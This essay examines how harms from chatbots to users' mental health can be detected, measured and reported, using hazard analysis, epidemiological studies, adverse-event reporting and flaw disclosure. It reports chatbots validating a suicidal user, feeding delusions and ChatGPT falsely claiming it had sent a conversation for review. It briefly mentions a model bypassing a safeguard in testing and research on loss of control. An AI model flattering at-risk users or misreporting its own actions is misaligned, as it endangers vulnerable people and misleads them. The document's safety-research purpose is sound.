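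In an invented case, a student tells a chatbot in the first week that failing an exam has made them miserable. The chatbot says anyone would feel that way, which is a kind and reasonable reply. In the second week the student is sleeping badly. In the third they have stopped seeing friends, and the chatbot agrees that they need space. By the fifth week they say that nobody would miss them, and the chatbot tells them how painful it must be to be so alone.

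The unsafe control action is continued validation as the signs of risk build up. None of the replies contains dangerous information, and the first would pass almost any test. An analyst would next ask why the chatbot carried on:

| Possible cause | Safety requirement |
|---|---|
| The scanning software scores each message separately | Combine signs from at least the past month |
| The chatbot assumes the student is only venting | Ask directly about safety when several signs appear |
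| Training rewarded validation because users liked it | Reward replies that gently question hopeless conclusions |
| Staff see ratings and usage but not rising risk | Report how often warning signs increase within an account |

A tester can turn each requirement into a simulated conversation with a pass mark. The last cause lies outside the chatbot, with the company, which is also a controller. It decides how to train the chatbot and when to withdraw it, and it needs feedback to do this well. The Raines allege this kind of failure, saying that OpenAI's systems flagged Adam's messages for months and nobody acted.

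The requirements should not depend on predicting who will die, which even trained professionals do poorly. In a study that Peart and colleagues cite, 1,538 people died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. A chatbot could become less validating with everyone who shows several warning signs and encourage them to talk to someone they trust. Many of them would not be in danger, but for most of those people the harm would be an unnecessary question.

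### What STPA has found in AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automated insulin system and image generators that artists used for storyboards. They repeatedly found that teams lacked feedback from one another. For example, developers often trained a model on data that another group had collected, but had no way to tell that group about problems.

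They also found that a system's abilities or uses can change faster than its safeguards, a cause of losses they considered particular to AI. OpenAI described a similar change when it admitted that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

Another finding was that an AI system's role can change. A doctor may treat a warning system's output as advice, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow it, the system in effect controls them. Something similar happened to Torres when he followed ChatGPT's instructions about his medicines and friends, though no employer had ordered him to.

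Other researchers have used STPA to study how people might lose control of advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) concludes that AI systems can create hazards while operating as their developers trained them to. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a requirement that safeguards always match a deployed model's actual abilities and autonomy. Both points apply to companion chatbots, but none of this work tested whether STPA would have revealed the danger to Brooks or Adam Raine before release.

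### The case for adversary-based threat models

Companies have good reason to build threat models around attackers and extreme harms. They can't release a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, wait for complaints and then withdraw it. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it tests extensively for known frontier risks before launch, while real-world use helps it find subtler problems such as changes in tone. Relying on use after launch is reasonable for finding absurd flattery, which most users could laugh at. It is much less reasonable when a chatbot's tone contributes to a death, which the company can't undo by correcting the chatbot.

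Even with better tests before release, developers still need to monitor their models afterwards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI described how its existing tests had missed unwanted behaviour by an internal model. It noticed the behaviour by monitoring a limited group of users, then paused access, wrote new tests and strengthened its safeguards. A chatbot developer could also release an update to a limited group and monitor it, but a three-day trial won't reveal a harm that takes five weeks to develop.

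Long tests are also expensive. A conversation with 21 user messages requires 21 replies instead of one, and the model has to process more text for each. Because of the cost, Peart and colleagues repeated each condition only 30 times with the three most expensive models, compared with 100 times for the others. A large developer can afford far more testing than a university, but it still can't simulate every kind of user for several weeks before every update. STPA could add to this burden, because it can produce many scenarios without estimating how likely each one is.

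A more basic limitation is that the analysts must choose which losses to list. Rismani and colleagues listed a patient's death as a loss for the insulin system, but for the image generators they listed losses of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. Faked sexual images would fit awkwardly into that list. If OpenAI's analysts had listed only crime, leaked data and offensive replies in 2024, they could have followed every step correctly and never considered emotional reliance.

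Deciding which losses are unacceptable is still easier than predicting how each one will happen. OpenAI could have recognized that a user losing touch with reality would be unacceptable without imagining a recruiter trying to save the world's encryption. The method would have helped less with the grief of Replika's users, because someone at the company would first have had to consider the end of a relationship with a chatbot a loss.

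## What outside reports miss and how they could be collected better

Even careful analysts will miss some possible losses, and developers will learn of those from users, reporters and courts. These outside reports rarely establish cause, favour dramatic cases, and usually come after the harm. Companies can also respond to them with hasty safeguards that cause other problems. Medicines regulators and software-security researchers have dealt with similar problems for decades, and many of the proposed remedies borrow from their methods.

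### Deaths that would have happened anyway

OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. The world's suicide rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, the last year for which the World Health Organization (WHO) has data, as UN News (2025) reported. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at that rate and the chatbot had no effect on them, the expected number of deaths would be:

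1,200,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 107,000 a year

That is nearly 300 a day. Many of these people would probably have told ChatGPT about their despair, as they might tell a friend, and some of their families would later find the conversations. A conversation with ChatGPT about suicide before a death is therefore not, by itself, evidence that ChatGPT contributed to it.

Both inputs are rough. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* gives only "more than 1 billion" users, which would mean about 89,000 deaths, and one person with several accounts or devices may count as several users. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives the 8.9 as an age-standardised rate, but ChatGPT's users don't match the standard mix of ages. They include few young children, who very rarely die by suicide, so the true figure may be higher. WHO's *Mental Health,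 Brain Health and Substance Use* adds that WHO has to model the rates for countries with about 61% of the world's suicides, and that under-reporting is likely. None of these corrections would bring the total close to the number of deaths in the lawsuits against OpenAI, which is probably a few dozen at most.

By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, it would contribute to about 1,070 extra deaths a year, and nobody could distinguish them from the other 107,000.

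National statistics wouldn't reveal them either. American suicides peaked in 2022, declined through 2024 and rose by nearly 250, about half a percent of the national total, in 2025, according to provisional figures in KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). ChatGPT was spreading rapidly both while suicides fell and when they rose, so the trend doesn't show whether it contributed to any deaths. A chatbot could also help some people and harm others, which would leave the total much the same.

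### What one transcript can establish

A case can show that a product's replies were defective without showing that they changed the outcome. For example, ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had sent their conversation to OpenAI for review, which was potentially dangerous regardless of what caused his beliefs.

Engineers can also replay a saved conversation on the same model many times. If the model gives a dangerous reply in 12 of 100 runs, they have found a fault and measured how often it occurs in that conversation, even if they don't know whether the reply harmed the person who reported it.

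This is enough to justify correcting the reply, but it doesn't show how many people the fault has harmed. A company or legislature needs some idea of that number before deciding whether a drastic measure, such as barring all teenagers, would do more good than harm.

### Studies that could measure cause

In a cohort study, researchers record how much people use chatbots, follow them for months or years, and compare how many heavy and light users fall ill. A cohort study of suicide would have to be enormous because suicide is so rare. Among 100,000 people, about nine would die by suicide in a year. If a tenth of them used chatbots heavily, researchers would expect only about one death among the heavy users.

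A case-control study needs fewer people because it starts with those who are already ill. Suppose researchers interview 400 patients in a first psychotic episode and 400 similar people without psychosis, and find that 60 of the patients and 30 of the others had used a chatbot for more than two hours a day. The odds of heavy use are 60/340 among the patients and 30/370 among the others, so the odds ratio is about 2.2. But someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, so the illness may have caused the heavy use. To rule this out, the researchers would need dated records of chatbot use from before the first symptoms.

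No published study of either kind seems to have tested whether chatbot users are more likely than similar non-users to develop psychosis or die by suicide. Existing studies cover milder problems or don't compare users with non-users.

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people, of whom 10.3% used generative AI daily. Daily users had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression, which would mean a rate of about 25% if the rate among other people were 20%. The survey can't show whether the AI use or the depression came first, but there is evidence that depression sometimes comes first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, partly because people wanted company or escape.

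Two hospital systems have searched their patients' records. The Vanderbilt study found 28 patients whose psychosis had apparently been made worse by chatbots. The other study, in Denmark, covered nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients between September 2022 and June 2025. According to PsyPost, the researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they found 38 patients whose illness seemed to have been made worse by chatbot use. The most common problems were delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

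The Danish rate, 0.07%, is about five times Vanderbilt's, but the Danish researchers counted more kinds of harm. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, led the study. He called the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only what a clinician had written down. He also thought that growing awareness among staff explained part of the rise in such notes. His team emphasised that they had not shown that chatbot use directly caused the harm, and they found some patients using chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms.

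### What researchers could learn from company data

Developers' A/B tests could answer part of the causal question because they assign users to versions at random, regardless of illness. Suppose a company gives each of two versions to a million people and counts those who show signs of suicidal planning. At the rate OpenAI estimated in October 2025, the old version would have about 1,500. If the new version had 1,800, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, which would rarely produce a gap of more than about 110.

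The count would still measure what people write rather than what happens to them. A more sympathetic version might prompt more people to disclose thoughts they already had, so the company would need clinicians to read a sample of the conversations before calling an increase in the count a harm. Even so, the count would be much better evidence about an update than thumbs-up ratings or a collection of tragic cases.

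Outsiders can't make this comparison without the company's cooperation. Researchers have had to rely on clinicians' notes or on logs that users donate, and neither includes a random comparison group. Approved researchers could submit questions to the company, which would analyze the logs with its own software and release only totals, so nobody outside would read a private conversation. OpenAI's 2025 study of emotional use covered more than 3 million conversations, so analysis on this scale is feasible. Linking conversations to medical records would reveal far more, but it should require each user's consent.

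Since October 2025 the EU's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request unpublished data from very large online platforms and search engines, including for research on risks to mental health. Legislators designed the act mainly for social networks, marketplaces and search engines, and it is unclear how much access it could give researchers to private conversations with chatbots.

### Which harms reach the public

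A harm is more likely to become a news story or a lawsuit if it leaves a transcript and has an identifiable victim. A lawsuit also needs a willing lawyer. American lawyers who represent injured people often take a share of any award instead of a fee, so they have little reason to accept a client whose losses, such as two friendships and a year of sleep, are unlikely to bring a large award.

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a recorded outcome, 35 (57%) concerned a suicide. Of the 21 articles about minors with a clear outcome, 19 concerned a death. Most articles relied on chat logs or screenshots, and only one relied mainly on police or medical records. Only four mentioned another possible explanation for what had happened.

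The review exaggerates some of this because the researchers used search terms such as "ChatGPT suicide". They also read only the first 100 Google News results for each search. They accepted articles from November 2022 onwards, but every article they included appeared after mid-September 2025, so their sample leaves out the first reports on Eugene Torres, Brooks and the Raines' lawsuit. A few famous cases also account for many of the articles.

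People who report to a support group describe a different mix of harms. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 such accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. The Human Line Project, the group Brooks helped found, had collected them through its website. The most common outcomes were social isolation (57%), the breakdown of a relationship (33%) and job loss (17%). Four accounts (2%) described a death by suicide. Clinicians identified delusional beliefs in 102 accounts, and nearly half of those included a belief that the AI was conscious.

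These reports are unverified and come from people who sought out somewhere to report harm, but they suggest that news coverage gives a poor picture of the less dramatic damage. They also show why a developer can't rely on affected users to come forward, since people who no longer recognise that something is wrong have no reason to report it. Relatives and friends described this loss of insight in 60% of their accounts, compared with 22% of users' own. They described isolation in 84%, compared with 31%. Relatives may, however, have reported more severe cases.

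Other harms have no one obvious to report them. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the harms that can develop even when a chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. If a flattering chatbot makes a million people slightly less willing to apologise after a quarrel, none of them will know how it harmed them.

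Surveys of people chosen without regard to whether AI has harmed them can fill part of this gap. In one survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure depends on how they remembered and interpreted the chatbot's replies. In a future survey, researchers could check how many such reports are accurate by asking a sample of the people who make them to share the conversations.

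### How medicines regulators collect suspicions

Drug trials are too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators collect reports after a medicine goes on sale. A useful report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. The reporter does not have to prove that the medicine caused the reaction. In the United States, doctors and patients can report voluntarily, but a manufacturer that learns of a serious reaction missing from the medicine's label must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days.

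Analysts then look for reactions that are reported unusually often with one product. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. In an invented example, a regulator has 2,000 reports about chatbot A, of which 120 (6%) describe delusions, and 8,000 about other chatbots, of which 160 (2%) do. The ratio is 6 ÷ 2 = 3, which would justify a closer look. The regulator can calculate it without knowing how many people use each chatbot.

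Publicity can distort the ratio. Suppose 80 of the 120 people wrote in only after reading a newspaper article about delusions and chatbot A. Without those 80 reports, the other 40 would make up about 2% of the remaining 1,920, the same share as for chatbot A's competitors. An unusual ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish harm by itself.

The system worked well in 1999 with a new American vaccine against rotavirus, a stomach infection. Officials had received 15 reports of infants with a dangerous bowel obstruction, too few to prove anything, but they suspended their recommendation of the vaccine while researchers ran a case-control study. The study found a much higher risk in the two weeks after the first dose, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. A chatbot company could likewise pause an update while it checks early reports.

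Reporting systems miss many harms. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Harms from chatbots would probably be reported even less often at first, since few doctors ask patients about chatbot use. But clinicians who do notice these harms can prompt a wider search. Vanderbilt searched its records because its staff had seen more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

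A version for chatbots would also need information that a report about a pill does not:

- **The exact model and date.** A tablet's ingredients stay the same, but a company can change a chatbot overnight.
- **The settings**, including whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.
- **The amount of use**, such as hours a day and the number of weeks, which takes the place of a dose.
- **The conversation itself**, if the user or family agrees to share it, because a summary may leave out who first suggested an idea.

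The Human Line Project's form for relatives asked which platform the person had used but not which model. Morrin and colleagues found that the harms had mostly begun in the second and third quarters of 2025. They noted that ChatGPT's flattering update and its memory of earlier chats had both arrived that April. But only 86 accounts gave a date. Without knowing the model and settings, the researchers couldn't tell whether either change was responsible or whether more people had started using chatbots.

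Someone independent of the developers would have to receive the reports, and developers would have to forward any they receive themselves. According to an article in Psychiatric Times (October 2025), technology companies neither carefully tracked the harms their chatbots caused nor reported them openly. A legal duty to forward serious complaints would have covered Brooks's complaint to OpenAI's customer support.

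### Reporting schemes in 2026

Several schemes already collect reports of AI harms, though none yet works like the system for medicines.

| Scheme | Who supplies the reports | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers and members of the public | No individual reports; the law requires yearly anonymous summaries from 2027 |
| EU AI Office | Developers of the most capable models | Reports are not generally public |
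| OECD monitor | Software that reads the news | Public summaries of more than 17,000 incidents |
| AI Incident Database | Contributors and volunteer editors | Public entries on more than 1,600 incidents |
| Human Line Project | Affected people, relatives and friends | Published research on 185 accounts |

The two government schemes have legal force, but outsiders can't yet judge whether they work. California's public channel is of little use to a bereaved family, since a single suicide usually doesn't qualify.

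The public collections are easier to assess, for example by checking how they recorded the Danish study. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an automatically generated entry about the study, bases its classification on the claim that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening illness "and even suicides". The Danish team had claimed no such causal link, and the university's announcement mentions suicidal thoughts but no deaths. The software may also have drawn on other news articles, but a reader who counted entries would still treat 38 uncertain cases as one proven incident.

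A medicines regulator would employ people to catch such errors and decide what to investigate next. The AI collections mostly just record cases, and no study seems to have shown that any of them has made a developer less likely to repeat a known failure. They are still useful for finding cases, as long as readers check the original sources.

### Reporting flaws before they cause harm

Even the best system for reporting injuries only collects reports after someone is hurt, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. Reports of near misses can give earlier warning. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system in which American pilots and air traffic controllers describe mistakes that could have led to an accident. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional error can usually avoid a penalty, so people have good reason to be candid. Staff at AI companies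 could report in the same way when, for example, a model bypasses a safeguard during testing. The method can't help if nobody notices a failure before the catastrophe.

Outsiders can also look for flaws deliberately. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed adapting the practice that software companies use for security holes. A researcher who finds one tells the company privately, gives it time to make a repair, and then publishes. The proposal has three parts:

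1. Researchers would submit standard reports that identify the system and version, explain how to reproduce the flaw, and say which policy it breaks. They would also follow agreed rules while testing.
2. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, beyond security alone, and promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith.
3. A coordinating body would pass each report to every company and agency it might concern.

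The third part matters because models often share faults. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all encouraged Brooks's beliefs, for example. Under this proposal, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all have received the transcript at once and tested their models on it.

Reporting systems designed for security flaws fit harmful conversations imperfectly. A security flaw can usually be exploited every time, whereas a chatbot may affirm a user's delusion in one run and question it in the next, so a report would need to include a failure rate. The problem may also appear only after hundreds of messages. A company can fix a security flaw without anyone objecting, but people disagree about how warm or frank a chatbot should be, so a developer might reasonably reject some reports, though it should have to explain why.

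Companies may also worry about receiving too many trivial complaints. Standard reports would make these easier to sort, and a company that receives feedback from a billion people already has this problem. The proposal's main weakness is that it depends on researchers choosing to test a product. They are more likely to test a famous chatbot in English than an obscure companion app in Tagalog.

### What hurried safeguards can cost

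Public pressure can also make a product worse for people who were never at risk. In October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He had a commercial reason to say so, since he was announcing looser rules, and he gave no figures. But the effect he described is plausible, because a novelist writing about a suicidal character or a nurse asking about overdoses can trigger a safeguard meant for people at risk.

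Age checks somewhat reduce users' privacy. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which many of them had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. A chatbot company that collects identity documents to protect teenagers takes on the same risk.

Users may also lose support. Rowe and colleagues found that Reddit posts about grief over lost companions increased after Character.AI restricted teenagers' chats. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and an increase in posts doesn't show how many teenagers were worse off overall. Some may have been better off a month later, but nobody seems to have followed them to check.

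A case from medicine shows why people who act on an alarming signal should also track what follows. In 2003 and 2004 the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people, and the news media covered the warnings heavily. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu et al., 2014) found that antidepressant use among adolescents then fell by about 31% relative to the earlier trend. An indirect measure of suicide attempts rose by about 22%, while deaths by suicide did not change. Critics disputed that measure, so the study doesn't prove that the warnings caused attempts. The fall in antidepressant use is harder to dispute, and some of the adolescents who went without the drugs probably needed them.

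A company can measure such side effects by introducing a safeguard in stages and choosing at random who gets it first. Suppose it starts moving distressed users to a more cautious model, and compares 100,000 users who have the safeguard with 100,000 who don't have it yet. The group with the safeguard receives 20 dangerous replies, compared with 50 in the other group, but 700 of its users abandon a conversation in distress, compared with 400. The safeguard would have reduced one danger and possibly created another, so the company could try a gentler handover before extending it to everyone.

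This approach doesn't suit every safeguard. If a chatbot is giving suicidal people information about methods, the company should not withhold a fix from half its users. The approach is better suited to changes in a chatbot's warmth, memory or willingness to discuss painful subjects, because the company often can't know in advance whether such a change will protect people or leave them without support.
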